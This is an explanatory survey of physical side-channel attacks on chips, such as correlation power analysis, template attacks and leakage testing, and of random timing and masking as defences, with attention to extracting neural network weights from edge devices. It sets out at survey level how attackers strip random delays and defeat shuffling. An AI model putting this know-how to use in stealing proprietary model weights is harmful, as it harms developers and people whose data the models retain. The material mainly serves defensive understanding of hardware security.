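# Random timing and masking as defences against side-channel theft of neural network weights

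## How does a running chip give away the numbers it computes with?

A side-channel attack recovers secret data from a side channel, a physical by-product of computation such as the power a chip draws, the radiation it gives off or the time it takes. Cryptographers have studied these attacks since the 1990s, at first mostly on smart cards, where the secret is an encryption key. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) traces work on attacking neural networks back to 2018. In these attacks the secret is usually the network's weights, the numbers fixed during training that determine how the network turns an input into an output.

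Chip designers have long used random timing and masking to protect cryptographic keys. Whether these defences also protect neural network weights depends on how the chip leaks information and what an attacker has to do to use it.

### Switching bits draw power

Most digital chips consist of CMOS gates, small circuits of paired transistors that each output a 0 or a 1. The wire behind a gate behaves like a tiny capacitor. When the output goes from 0 to 1, the power supply has to charge it; when the output stays put, the gate draws very little. Standaert, in *Introduction to Side-Channel Attacks*, gives the average power of this switching as

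P = C · V² · p · f

where C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and p the probability that the gate goes from 0 to 1 in a clock cycle. Only p depends on the data. The charging current also produces a magnetic field, so a coil held near the chip picks up much the same information as a probe on the power line.

Running time can leak secrets more directly. Some implementations of RSA, a public-key cipher, perform an extra multiplication for each secret bit that is 1, so the total time depends on the number of 1s. A power recording may also show the bits one after another.

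A trace is a long list of side-channel measurements taken at successive moments during one run of the computation. A single bit usually has only a small effect on a trace. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011), in *Introduction to differential power analysis*, recorded 4,000 traces of a smart card running AES, the standard block cipher, with a key they knew. They picked the moment when the card computed a certain value and sorted the traces by the last bit of that value. On a scale from 0 to 255, the measurements at that moment averaged 116.9 when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0, each with a standard deviation of about 10. A 1 drew less power than a 0 only because of how the circuit happened to be designed. The two groups overlap so much that you can tell little about the bit from one measurement, but averaging thousands of measurements easily separates the two cases.

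To analyse more than one bit at a time, an attacker needs a leakage model, a rule that predicts the measured signal from the value being processed. Two simple models are most common in the literature. The Hamming-weight model assumes the signal is proportional to the number of 1 bits in the value, so 0110 counts as 2. The Hamming-distance model counts the bits that change when a new value overwrites an old one, so going from 0101 to 0110 also counts as 2. Hamming distance is closer to the physics because the chip uses energy when bits switch. The two models agree on chips that reset a wire to zero before each new value. Both treat all bits as equal, although in real circuits some bits affect the signal slightly more than others. In the experience of Kocher and colleagues, the models fit software on some 8-bit microcontrollers reasonably well but fit large processors less well.

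### Guessing a secret by correlation

Correlation power analysis (CPA) uses a leakage model to recover secret values. *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model* (Brier, Clavier and Olivier, 2004) described it for ciphers, but multiplication illustrates the principle just as well. Suppose a chip multiplies known inputs by a secret whole number that the attacker knows is 3, 5 or 7. The attacker records the chip's power consumption for five inputs, then calculates the product each candidate would give for each input and counts the 1s in its binary form. For input 11, the candidate 5 gives 55, which is 110111 in binary and has five 1s.

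| Known input | Measured power (arbitrary units) | Predicted weight if secret is 3 | If secret is 5 | If secret is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 18.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 11 | 19.7 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 13 | 13.5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Correlation with the measurements** | | −0.25 | 0.97 | 0.15 |

The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two series rise and fall together. The column for 5, the secret value, follows the measurements almost perfectly. The attacker doesn't need to know how much power one bit uses or how much the rest of the chip draws, because correlation doesn't depend on scale or offset.

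If 10 had been among the candidates in this example, it would have tied with 5 on every input, because doubling a binary number only shifts its bits one place to the left. More traces would not break the tie, but a different leakage model could, such as one that counts how many bits flip in a register. If the chip adds the product to a register that already holds 1, then for an input of 1 the register changes to 6 if the weight is 5, which flips three bits, and to 11 if the weight is 10, which flips two.

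Nearly correct guesses are also a problem in attacks on ciphers. AES begins by combining each input byte with a key byte through XOR, which flips the bits of one value wherever the other has a 1. Brier and colleagues show that a guess with k wrong bits out of m keeps a fraction (m − 2k)/m of the true correlation, so a guess with one wrong bit in a byte keeps three quarters of it. AES then passes the result through a scrambling table, the S-box. The attacker does better to predict the S-box's output, because similar guesses give very different predictions there. Multiplication by a weight is not followed by such a table, so an attacker cannot separate similar guesses this way.

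CPA is so dangerous for keys because it can recover them one piece at a time. A 128-bit AES key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, but each of its 16 bytes has only 256, and the attacker can test each byte separately on the same set of traces.

### How many traces an attacker needs

Real measurements are far noisier than the table. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the data-dependent part of a measurement divided by the variance of the noise. If the measured power is a constant times the Hamming distance plus independent noise, which is the model that Brier and colleagues use, the correlation ρ for the right guess satisfies

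ρ² = SNR / (1 + SNR)

*Introduction to Side-Channel Analysis* (Standaert, 2016) gives the number of traces that CPA needs as roughly c/ρ², where c is a small constant that depends on the number of candidates and how sure the attacker wants to be. Together the two formulas give c · (1 + 1/SNR), so when the noise is large, halving the SNR doubles the number of traces. For the single bit in the smart-card experiment above, the SNR is about 0.06.

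Noise in this sense includes everything the attacker does not predict, even other parts of the same computation. In Standaert's example, an attacker recovers a key byte from 10 traces of a chip that processes 8 bits at a time. On a 32-bit version, the attacker still predicts 8 bits while 24 others switch alongside them, so the correlation halves and the attack needs 40 traces. A 128-bit version needs 160. The number of traces grows only in proportion to the amount of hardware, so widening the chip is an inefficient defence.

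All of this assumes that the same position in every trace shows the same operation. In practice, recordings start a little early or late, clocks drift, and the timing of an operation may vary from run to run, which engineers call jitter. Attackers usually correct for this by sliding each trace along a reference trace until the difference between the two is smallest. This step is called alignment, which random delays are meant to disrupt. Kocher and colleagues note that differential power analysis, an older relative of CPA, can succeed without correct alignment, but that good alignment lowers the number of traces required.

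### Learning the leakage from a second device

CPA relies on a guess about how the chip leaks, which a profiled attack replaces with measurements. The attacker takes a similar device whose secrets they know or can set, and records how its signal behaves for each possible value. In the classical version, called the template attack, the attacker fits a bell curve to the measurements for each value, typically from a few hundred to a few thousand traces. The attacker then computes how probable each value is given a trace from the target, and multiplies these probabilities across traces.

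The gain from profiling can be modest. In the worked example in Standaert's introduction, an attack on the older cipher DES, CPA succeeded after about 100 encryptions and the template attack after about 50. Profiling helps by supplying a better leakage model rather than better statistics. Mangard, Oswald and Standaert (2011), in *One for all*, showed that the standard attacks on single moments of a trace are essentially equivalent when they start from the same leakage model. Profiling also moves work from the target to the copy, so a single-trace attack may need one trace from the target and many thousands from the attacker's own device.

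### Testing for leakage without an attack

A designer who wants to check a defence could mount every known attack on it, which takes skill and is never finished. Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2015), in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*, proposed a statistical test instead, which engineers now call test vector leakage assessment (TVLA). In its most common form the tester records one group of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs, all with the same key. At every moment of the trace the tester then computes Welch's t-value:

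t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(s²A / nA + s²B / nB)

Here s² is the variance within a group and n is the number of traces in it. A value far from zero means the signal depends on the data.

The usual threshold is a t-value of 4.5 in either direction. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, put the chance of a false alarm at about 1 in 100,000 per moment, so a test on traces with 10,000 independent moments would raise a false alarm about one time in ten. Goodwill and colleagues therefore require a second experiment on fresh traces, and fail a device only if the t-value crosses the threshold at the same moment and in the same direction both times. The smart card above would fail if the tester sorted its traces by the leaking bit. With about 2,000 traces in each group, the t-value is around 15, and about 170 per group would be enough to reach 4.5.

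A failed test proves that the traces depend on the data, but not that anyone can extract the key. A pass is harder to interpret, because it means only that a certain number of traces showed no difference in averages. The test can miss a leak that is too small to detect with that many traces. It can also miss a leak that appears only when an attacker combines several moments of the trace, unless the tester first processes the traces to look for it. Standaert (2017), in *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, describes TVLA as a qualitative tool and objects to its use as a certificate of safety. Claims about a countermeasure therefore call for some caution when the main evidence is a passed t-test.

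### What a neural network computes

Inference, the use of a trained network, is mostly multiplication and addition. The network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The results become inputs to the next layer. In image networks, many layers are convolutions, which apply one small set of weights repeatedly across the image, but the arithmetic is the same.

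A processor builds up the sum in multiply-accumulate (MAC) steps:

z₍ᵢ₊₁₎ = zᵢ + wᵢ · xᵢ, starting from z₀ = 0

where x is an input, w its weight and z the running sum. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 5 and −4 and a bias of 1, the sum goes from 0 to 10, to −2, to −1, and ReLU turns it into 0. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, model the leakage of inference as the Hamming weight of this running sum, or as the Hamming distance between one running sum and the next.

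CPA applies directly to neural network weights. An attacker who knows the inputs can predict the first running sum for each guess at the first weight, then keep the guess whose predictions correlate best with the measurements. The attacker then fixes that weight and moves on to the second. A wrong weight corrupts the predictions for the weights after it, so the procedure is more fragile than the attack on AES, where the attacker can recover each key byte independently. Graphics processors (GPUs) are harder to attack because they perform many MAC steps at once, and every step the attacker is not predicting acts as noise, as the extra bits did in the wider AES chips.

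How a chip stores a weight determines how many candidate values there are and which of them are hard to tell apart. Small devices often store weights as 8-bit integers, which allow 256 candidates. Multiplying each integer by a common scale factor gives the real number it represents. Negative integers are normally stored in two's complement, where −1 is 11111111 and +1 is 00000001, so weights that are close in value can have very different Hamming weights. Binarised networks store only one bit per weight.

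Larger networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign s, an exponent e and a fraction f and represent

(−1)ˢ · 2ᵉ · (1.f)

The 16-bit format has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, and the 32-bit format has one, eight and 23. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 patterns and 32 bits about 4.3 billion, so an attacker who tries every candidate has far more work with the 32-bit format. Both formats also have limited precision. The nearest 16-bit number to 0.1 is 0.0999755859375. Neighbouring 16-bit values lie about 0.001 apart between 1 and 2 and about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16. When a small product is added to a large running sum, rounding therefore removes part of the product, and two slightly different weights can produce exactly the same sum. An attacker then cannot use the trace for that input to distinguish the two weights. Cipher arithmetic does not round,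 because it works on bits and integers.

### Who can measure, and what they already know

Developers protect weights because they are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, cite an estimate that training large models such as GPT-4 costs more than $100 million. They add that a network may retain parts of its training data, which can include medical records. A stolen copy also helps an attacker prepare attacks on the original, because the attacker can search the copy at leisure for inputs that the network misclassifies. An approximate copy is enough for most of these purposes, whereas a cryptographic key must be recovered exactly. An attacker may aim for exact extraction, which recovers every bit of the weights, or functional extraction, which yields a network that performs about as well.

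The secret here is the network's weights and biases. The architecture (the number, type and size of the layers) may also be secret, but papers on weight extraction usually assume the attacker knows it, because many developers reuse published designs and other side-channel attacks can reveal it. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) list what attackers in this literature have: physical proximity to the device, equipment to record power or radiation, and an identical device for profiling. Attackers seeking the weights also know the input values and, in some papers, the hardware design. The list also assumes that the target has no countermeasures, so the surveyed attacks show that unprotected networks leak but are little evidence of how well a defended one would hold up.

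Anyone who has the device can easily get close enough to the chip to measure it. Manufacturers increasingly put trained networks into cameras, drones and cars, and the buyer of such an edge device can open it and record as many traces as they have time for. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine.

A customer who uses a network over the internet cannot place a probe on the server, though the data centre's operator could. A remote user is mostly limited to what software can observe, such as response times, traffic in a shared cache or the power readings that some processors report. Qaiss and colleagues note that researchers have used such readings to work out a network's architecture, but think the readings may be too coarse to reveal weights. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an exception, a remote power attack on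 rented reconfigurable chips, though it recovered a network's inputs and not its weights. The main concern for weights is an attacker who has physical possession of the device.

Hiding makes a chip's leakage harder to use but leaves the values it computes unchanged. For example, it can insert random delays or shuffle the order of independent operations. Masking splits each secret value into random shares and computes on those, so the signal from any one share is unrelated to the secret.

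## How does random timing slow an attacker down, and how is it undone?

CPA relies on the same operation occurring at the same position in every trace, and random timing varies that position. The secret value leaks as much as before, but the attacker no longer knows where in each trace to find it.

### What moves in the trace

The simplest defence is a random delay. At several points in the program, the processor runs an empty loop a random number of times, which delays everything after it. *Efficient Use of Random Delays in Embedded Software* (Tunstall and Benoit, 2007) shows three recordings of a program that line up until such a delay begins. The loop then appears as a repeating pattern, and after it the recordings are out of step. Hardware can produce the same effect in smaller steps. *Differential Power Analysis in the Presence of Hardware Countermeasures* (Clavier, Coron and Dabbous,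 2000) studies random process interrupts, in which the processor inserts single dummy instructions between the real ones, so the recordings drift out of step gradually.

An attacker who can recognise empty instructions can delete them from the trace. *Protecting AES Software Implementations on 32-Bit Processors Against Power Analysis*, by Tillich, Herbst and Mangard, therefore recommends dummy operations that perform real computations on meaningless data. Their version of AES encrypts the real block at a random position among several dummy blocks.

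A randomised clock changes the chip's speed at random moments without inserting anything. This stretches some parts of the trace and squeezes others. Ordinary alignment cannot correct this, because each operation changes in width as well as position.

Shuffling changes the order of the work but not the length or general look of the trace. In each round, AES looks up 16 bytes in the S-box, and no lookup depends on another, so the chip can do them in a new random order every time. The attacker can still see 16 lookups at the usual places but doesn't know which byte each one belongs to. Aligning the traces doesn't help, because the lookups already line up.

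### What the uncertainty costs

Suppose the target operation falls at a given position in a fraction p of the traces. In those traces, the measurement at that position contains the signal the attacker predicts. In the rest, it shows an unrelated operation, which on average adds nothing to the agreement between predictions and measurements. If the overall spread of the measurements stays about the same, the correlation drops from ρ to pρ. The number of traces CPA needs is roughly proportional to 1/ρ², so it rises by a factor of 1/p².

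If an operation is equally likely to fall at any of 100 positions, p = 0.01. A correlation that would be 0.5 without the defence then falls to 0.005, and the attacker needs 10,000 times as many traces, so an attack that took 50 traces would now take 500,000.

The attacker can do much better by summing the measurements at all 100 positions of each trace before calculating the correlation. The sum always includes the target operation, so the signal is back at full strength, but it also includes the noise from all 100 positions. If the noise is independent across positions, the sum has 100 times the noise variance of a single measurement and 10 times the standard deviation. The correlation then falls only to about 0.05, and the attack needs about 100 times as many traces as it would without random timing, or 5,000. In general, k equally likely positions multiply the number of traces needed by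 k² without summing and by about k with it.

The lower figure depends on the assumption about noise. If a slow drift in the supply voltage pushed all 100 measurements up or down together, the noise in the sum would have 100 times the standard deviation of a single measurement, and summing would gain nothing unless the attacker first filtered out the drift. With summing, the number of traces needed can also rise by less than a factor of k. When the dummy instructions all draw the same power, the extra positions add only measurement noise, which is small on a quiet chip. At an SNR of 1, for example, the formula c · (1 + 1/SNR) gives about a 50-fold rise for 100 such positions.

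Clavier and colleagues derived both results for a smart card running DES. In their example, the processor has a 12% chance of inserting a dummy instruction in each cycle, and the target operation comes after 1,600 real cycles. Its position then varies with a standard deviation of about 14 cycles, which they treat as an even spread over 28. The attacker needs 28², or 784, times as many traces without summing and 28 times as many with it. An attack that takes 120 traces on an unprotected card would therefore take about 94,000 without summing and 3,360 with it. Clavier and colleagues also carried out the attack without summing, but thought it improbable in practice because it needs so many traces.

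*Hardware Countermeasures against DPA* (Mangard, 2004) gives designers a method, based on this kind of reasoning, for calculating how a combination of countermeasures changes the number of traces before they build the chip. For AES with both shuffling and N dummy blocks, Tillich and colleagues get p = 1/(16 · (N + 1)). Three dummy blocks give 64 possible positions, which multiplies the number of traces by 4,096 for a naive attacker and by 64 for one who sums. Doubling the number of blocks doubles the work for the attacker who sums, but it also roughly doubles the running time. This is a poor exchange by the standards of cryptography, where one more key bit doubles the work of guessing the key and adds almost no work for the user.

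### Why many short delays form a bell curve

A single long random delay at the start of the program could place the target operation anywhere in a wide range with equal probability. But it would be easy to remove, because it shifts the rest of the trace by the same amount and the attacker only has to shift it back. Designers therefore scatter many short random delays through the program, so the timing of the target operation depends on the sum of the delays before it.

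Sums of independent random numbers tend to fall near the middle of their range. Two dice make 7 in six ways and 12 in only one, and with more dice the extremes become rarer. If each of N independent delays has mean μ and variance σ², the total has mean Nμ and variance Nσ², and its distribution approaches a bell curve as N grows. The average time lost to delays therefore grows in proportion to N, but the standard deviation, which measures the spread that protects the secret, grows only in proportion to √N.

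Coron and Kizhvatov (2009), in *An Efficient Method for Random Delay Generation in Embedded Software*, measured random delays on an 8-bit microcontroller running AES. The 32 delays before the target operation could add up to more than 1,400 cycles, but their total averaged 720 cycles with a standard deviation of only 79. The operation therefore fell within a window of about 320 cycles in about 95% of runs.

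Tunstall and Benoit had made very short and very long delays more likely than medium ones. This widens the bell curve of the total delay somewhat, but it remains a bell curve because the individual delays are still independent. Coron and Kizhvatov's method, the floating mean, makes the delays within a run depend on one another. The chip first draws a random base length m for the run, and every delay in that run lies between m and m + b, where b is a small constant. One run has mostly short delays and another mostly long ones, so the variations no longer cancel out, and the spread of the total grows in proportion to the number of delays, N. For nearly the same average delay as Tunstall and Benoit's method, the standard deviation of the total rose from 129 cycles to 442.

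A run with a small m would also finish early, so an attacker could time the runs and keep only the short ones. To prevent this, the chip reverses the pattern halfway, so a run that began with short delays ends with long ones.

Coron and Kizhvatov reported a flaw in their own method a year later, in *Analysis and Improvement of the Random Delay Countermeasure of CHES 2009*. With their experimental settings, m could take only 16 values. Raising m by one lengthened each of the 32 delays by one pass through the loop, so the total delay changed in steps of 32 passes. Its distribution therefore had 16 separate peaks instead of a flat plateau. Each peak had a standard deviation of about six passes, and an attacker could concentrate on the peaks. Choosing m in steps of one eighth brought the peaks so close together that they merged.

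They also stopped judging such methods by variance. If an operation occurs at either end of a range with equal probability, its timing has a larger variance than if it were spread evenly over the range, yet the attacker's signal only halves. The protection depends on the probability of the most likely position, which is the p in the 1/p² rule. Here, each position is one pass through the delay loop, which takes three cycles.

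| Delays before the target operation | Average total delay (cycles) | Probability of the likeliest position | Traces for CPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Independent, all lengths equally likely | 720 | 0.0144 | 2,500 |
| Tunstall and Benoit | 860 | 0.0092 | 7,000 |
| Floating mean | 862 | 0.0040 | 45,000 |
| Improved floating mean | 953 | 0.0020 | more than 150,000 |

The rule works fairly well for comparing one kind of delay with another. It predicts a 13-fold rise from independent delays to the floating mean, and the measured rise was 18-fold. It is far off for the step from no delays to independent ones, where it predicts a rise of about 4,800-fold and the measured rise was 50-fold. Coron and Kizhvatov exclude the undelayed chip from the comparison because its correlation, about 0.6, was much higher than the others. The prediction may also be off because the chip handles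 the same byte in several neighbouring cycles, so slightly shifted traces still overlap.

All the trace counts in the table come from CPA on raw traces, without alignment or summing. They can be used to compare how well the delays scatter the operation, but an attacker who first tries to undo the delays may need far fewer traces.

### Shuffling and the leak of the order

Summing also works against shuffling, and older evaluations usually assumed that the attacker would use it. *Shuffling Against Side-Channel Attacks* (Veyrat-Charvillon, Medwed and colleagues, 2012) showed that a profiled attack can do better than summing. For each guess at a key byte, the attacker calculates how well each of the 16 lookups fits, as a probability, and averages the results. A lookup that clearly belongs to another byte then counts for little, whereas in a plain sum it adds as much noise as any other.

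A more serious weakness is that the chip has to read from memory which byte comes next, and this read leaks like any other. How much the leak helps the attacker depends on how the chip chooses the order. One method that takes little computation is to pick a random starting byte and continue in sequence, wrapping round after the last byte. This allows only 16 orders, and all 16 noisy measurements give evidence about the same starting byte, so the attacker can combine them. A full random permutation allows 16!, or about 2 × 10¹³, orders, which is far too many to try one by one when the measurements are noisy.

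Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues tested both on an 8-bit microcontroller. The version with a random starting byte was as easy to attack as AES without any shuffling. Full permutations held up better, but they leaked unexpectedly because the chip kept the 16 bytes in different registers, and each register drew slightly different power. An attacker could therefore partly tell from the power measured during a lookup which byte the chip was processing. Even hiding the order perfectly would not be enough, so Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues suggest randomising the registers as well.

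Full permutations were slow in earlier designs. Unprotected AES took 2,739 cycles on this microcontroller, and a straightforward shuffled version took 30,202. Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues cut this to 6,934 cycles by shuffling the addresses of code blocks instead of looking up each piece of data indirectly. Neither figure includes deriving the round keys.

In their simulations, once the noise was large, the information an attacker could extract fell at the same rate for shuffled and unshuffled chips as noise increased. Shuffling thus multiplies the number of traces an attacker needs by a constant factor. They say that shuffling amplifies existing noise but cannot create it, so it does little for a chip whose signal is clean.

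### Cutting the delays out

A delay loop repeats the same few instructions, so it repeats the same few power values. In *Efficient Removal of Random Delays from Embedded Software Implementations* (2012), Durvaux, Renauld and colleagues could see the loops of the floating-mean method in a trace with the naked eye. An attacker can automate this with pattern matching, by sliding a short sample of the loop along the trace and deleting the stretches that correlate strongly with it. The attacker can equally well search for the cipher's own operations, which look much the same in every run.

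Simple matching becomes unreliable when the noise is high or the delays are less regular. Durvaux and colleagues therefore used a hidden Markov model, which describes a system that moves between states with known probabilities while an observer sees only a noisy signal from each state. In their model, a state is one clock cycle of the program. The program is fixed, so each cycle has only one possible successor, except at the end of each pass through a delay loop, where the processor either repeats the loop or moves on.

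The full model had about 6,000 states but only 26 different kinds of cycle. Durvaux and colleagues learned the typical power consumption of each kind from a training device on which they had fixed the length of the delays. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for such models, then finds the most probable path through the states for a whole trace. At every clock cycle it keeps only the best path to each state, which makes the computation manageable despite the enormous number of possible paths. The most probable path shows how many times each loop ran, so the attacker can cut the loops out of the trace.

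A single cycle could be identified correctly from its power consumption alone only 29% of the time, compared with about 4% for a blind guess. Once the algorithm also took the order of the program into account, it removed the delays almost perfectly, because a misread cycle rarely fits with the cycles around it. CPA then recovered the key after about 100 traces, nearly the same number as on a chip with no delays. Removing the delays took up to ten minutes of computing per trace.

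Durvaux and colleagues compare this with the 45,000 traces that Coron and Kizhvatov needed, and say the older attack used summing. But Coron and Kizhvatov used raw traces, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage over summing. The main result, that the delays made the chip barely harder to attack than an unprotected one, doesn't depend on this comparison.

Next, Durvaux and colleagues added artificial noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.001, the model still found the right length for 95% of the delays, although it identified single cycles only 8% of the time. At about 0.0002 it failed, but at that level even an unprotected chip would have needed more than 10,000 traces to attack. Random delays began to help only where noise already gave considerable protection, even though they are meant to make up for a lack of noise on small chips.

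The defence still failed in simulations that replaced the loops with random instructions to make the delays less regular. The algorithm could no longer identify exactly what happened during a delay, but it still found the cipher's operations on either side. Dummy computations identical to the real ones would defeat the algorithm completely, but an attacker could still sum over the real computation and its copies. The effort required would grow only in proportion to the number of computations summed.

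The attack can also work without a training device. Every encryption began with 40 cycles in a fixed order, which gave a rough first estimate of what some instructions look like in a trace. Using it, the algorithm labelled between 50% and 70% of a trace's cycles correctly. Durvaux and colleagues used these labels to improve the estimate, then ran the algorithm again. After at most ten rounds on a single trace, the algorithm got every delay length right.

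### Networks that tolerate or find the shifts

A convolutional network applies the same weights at each position in its input, so it can detect the same pattern in different places. Cagli, Dumas and Prouff (2017), in *Convolutional Neural Networks with Data Augmentation against Jitter-Based Countermeasures*, used such networks for profiled attacks on jittered traces. The network estimates the secret value directly from the raw trace, so the attacker doesn't have to align the traces or select the moments that leak.

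The network needs to be trained on traces with many different displacements, and recording enough of them would take a long time. Cagli and colleagues created more examples by randomly deforming the traces they had, for instance by shifting them. This technique, called data augmentation, is also used in image recognition, where networks are trained on slightly moved or rotated pictures. The attack succeeded against several kinds of jitter, including the jitter from an unsteady clock on a modern secure chip.

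Krček and colleagues later found that convolutional networks handle realistic timing shifts poorly unless the training includes heavy augmentation, as *Breaking Probabilistic Side-Channel Defenses* (Eskandarpour, Soltani and Jannati, 2026) notes. A designer can therefore still make the attacker's training harder by widening the range of the jitter.

Outside the laboratory, an attacker may not know when the encryption starts. Galli, Chiari and Zoni (2024), in *Hound*, addressed this problem on a chip whose clock switched at random between 760 frequencies from 5 to 100 MHz, changing 41 times on average during one AES encryption. They trained a network to classify short stretches of a trace as the start of an encryption, the rest of one, or other activity. They used 262,144 training traces from an identical device and left its randomised clock on, because they assumed that the attacker could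 not switch it off.

The network found every encryption in the test traces. A second network then recovered the AES key from 74 encryptions when they ran back to back, and from 571 when other programs ran in between. Of three older methods for finding encryptions, two found none. The third, designed to handle random delays, failed against the randomised clock and reported many times more encryptions than there were.

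The AES software in the key-recovery experiment had no masking, and Galli and colleagues give no trace count for the same chip with a steady clock. The experiment therefore shows that a well-prepared attacker defeated the defence, but not how much the defence slowed the attack. Most of the effort went into the training device, from which the attacker collected more than 3,500 traces for every encryption needed from the target.

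Eskandarpour and colleagues attacked DES protected by random dummy operations. They trained a recurrent network, which processes its input in order and retains information from earlier steps, to recognise real cipher operations. The network discards the parts of a trace that look like dummies, and CPA or a template-style attack is then applied to the rest. This raises the SNR, because the discarded parts contain noise but no information about the key. The method needed substantially fewer traces than CPA alone, and it worked whether 30% or 70% of the operations were dummies. It requires a reference device on which the attacker can turn the dummies off. They consider this feasible when the attacker controls the firmware or can get an older version without the defence, but a manufacturer could prevent both.

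### What jitter still achieves

Random timing still increases the number of traces an attack needs, by an amount that depends on the attacker's method. Plain CPA on raw traces needs about 1/p² times as many, and an attacker who sums needs about k times as many. An attacker with a good model of the program may need no more than before. *Practical Evaluation of DPA Countermeasures on Reconfigurable Hardware* (Moradi, Mischke and Paar, 2011) also found, in tests on a reconfigurable chip, that shuffling and added noise increased the number of traces required.

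Even a modest increase in the number of traces an attack needs can stop it if the supply of traces is limited. Suppose a device changes its key after 1,000 encryptions. An attack that needs 50 traces succeeds easily, but if jitter raises that number 100-fold, to 5,000, the key changes long before the attacker has enough. Jitter helps much less on a device that never changes its key, because the attacker can keep recording.

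Jitter also makes it harder to reduce noise in the measurements. On a chip with steady timing, an attacker who can repeat the same input can average many recordings to reduce the noise. Durvaux and colleagues note that random delays prevent this. To average the recordings, the attacker must first remove the delays from each one, which is harder because the noise has not yet been reduced.

Increasing the number of traces an attacker needs does not protect against an attack that uses only one trace from the target. The attacker doesn't have to align multiple target traces, but still has to find the right moments within that one.

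The evidence for random timing is weakest when it is the only defence on a small, low-noise microcontroller, where attacks on delays and low-overhead shuffling did about as well as attacks on unprotected code. Tillich and colleagues conclude that AES software needs both masking and random timing, since neither withstands attack alone. They also describe attacks that break the combination, which again overcome the random timing by summing over the possible positions.

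## How does masking protect a value, and when does the protection hold?

Unlike random timing, masking keeps the secret value itself out of the computation. The chip computes only on random shares of the value and combines them at the end to produce the result.

### Splitting a value into shares

In Boolean sharing, the XOR of all the shares gives the value, while in arithmetic sharing the shares add up to the value once any carry beyond the top bit is dropped. Suppose the secret is the 4-bit number 6, or 0110 in binary, and the chip draws the random mask 13, or 1101. The mask is the first share in both schemes. The second Boolean share is 0110 XOR 1101 = 1011. The second arithmetic share is 6 − 13 = −7, which becomes 9 because 4-bit numbers wrap round at 16.

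The chip draws a fresh mask for every run, and all 16 masks are equally likely. Whatever the secret is, each mask gives a different second share, so the second share is also equally likely to be any of the 16 values. Someone who sees only one of the shares therefore learns nothing about the secret, even after a million runs.

The two shares together determine the secret, so their combined leakage still depends on it. Suppose the signal follows the Hamming weight and the attacker adds the measurements of both Boolean shares. Where the secret has a 1, only one of the shares has a 1, which adds exactly 1 to the total. Where the secret has a 0, the shares have the same bit, which adds either 0 or 2. Both cases add 1 on average, but the amount varies from run to run only where the secret has a 0.

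| Secret | Possible totals of the two Hamming weights | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 0001 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 0110 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 0111 | 3, 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 1111 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The average is the same for every secret, so ordinary CPA fails here and a TVLA test that compares averages would find no leak. But an attacker can still learn from the variance how many 1s the secret contains. If the chip handles the shares at different moments, the attacker can subtract the average from each of the two measurements, multiply the results, and correlate the products with the predictions. With n shares, the attacker has to combine n measurements. The masking order is n − 1, the number of shares an attacker can see without learning anything about the secret.

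### Computing on shares

A chip can perform some operations on each share separately. To XOR two shared values, it XORs their first shares, then their second shares, and so on, so it never combines two shares of the same value. To flip a shared bit, it flips only one of the shares. Every linear function can be computed share by share, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of shares.

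Multiplication is harder. For single bits, multiplication is the AND operation. If a = a₁ ⊕ a₂ and b = b₁ ⊕ b₂, then

ab = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂

The two middle products are cross-terms, which combine the first share of one value with the second share of the other. The chip needs all four products, but it can't simply add them up. The first two add up to a₁b, which is always 0 when b is 0 but is 1 half the time when b is 1, so a single measurement at that moment would leak b.

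Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, in *Private Circuits*, solved this problem in 2003 with a fresh random bit z for each multiplication. For two shares, their method gives

c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ z

c₂ = a₂b₂ ⊕ ((z ⊕ a₁b₂) ⊕ a₂b₁)

The random bit cancels out when c₁ and c₂ are combined. The order of operations matters because if the chip combined the two cross-terms before adding z, that intermediate result would always be 0 when a = b = 0 but would be 1 half the time when a = b = 1.

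Computing the AND of two values a and b, each split into n shares, requires every share of a to be multiplied by every share of b, which takes n² products. Each pair of shares also needs its own random bit, or n(n − 1)/2 bits in all. With six shares, every AND therefore takes 36 products and 15 random bits. *Breaking Masked Implementations with Many Shares on 32-bit Software Platforms* (Bronchain and Standaert, 2021) attacks AES software that computes the S-box with 32 ANDs and 83 XORs. With two shares, the ANDs take 128 products and the XORs take 166 operations. With six shares, these rise to 1,152 and 498, so the multiplications soon dominate the running time as shares are added.

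Boolean sharing suits ciphers such as AES, while arithmetic sharing suits computations that mostly add and multiply ordinary numbers. An algorithm that needs both has to convert between them. *Bitslicing Arithmetic/Boolean Masking Conversions for Fun and Profit* (Bronchain and Cassiers, 2022) describes these conversions as limiting the speed of masked lattice-based post-quantum cryptography.

Ishai and colleagues also proved that their method is secure in the probing model, where the attacker can read any t wires of the circuit exactly during a clock cycle but sees nothing of the others. The proof shows that someone who doesn't know the secret could simulate the values on those t wires, so the wires cannot reveal anything about it. The original version needs 2t + 1 shares, because a single probe on a product such as a₁b₂ depends on shares with two different indices. They note that a small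 change to how the chip computes these products reduces this to t + 1.

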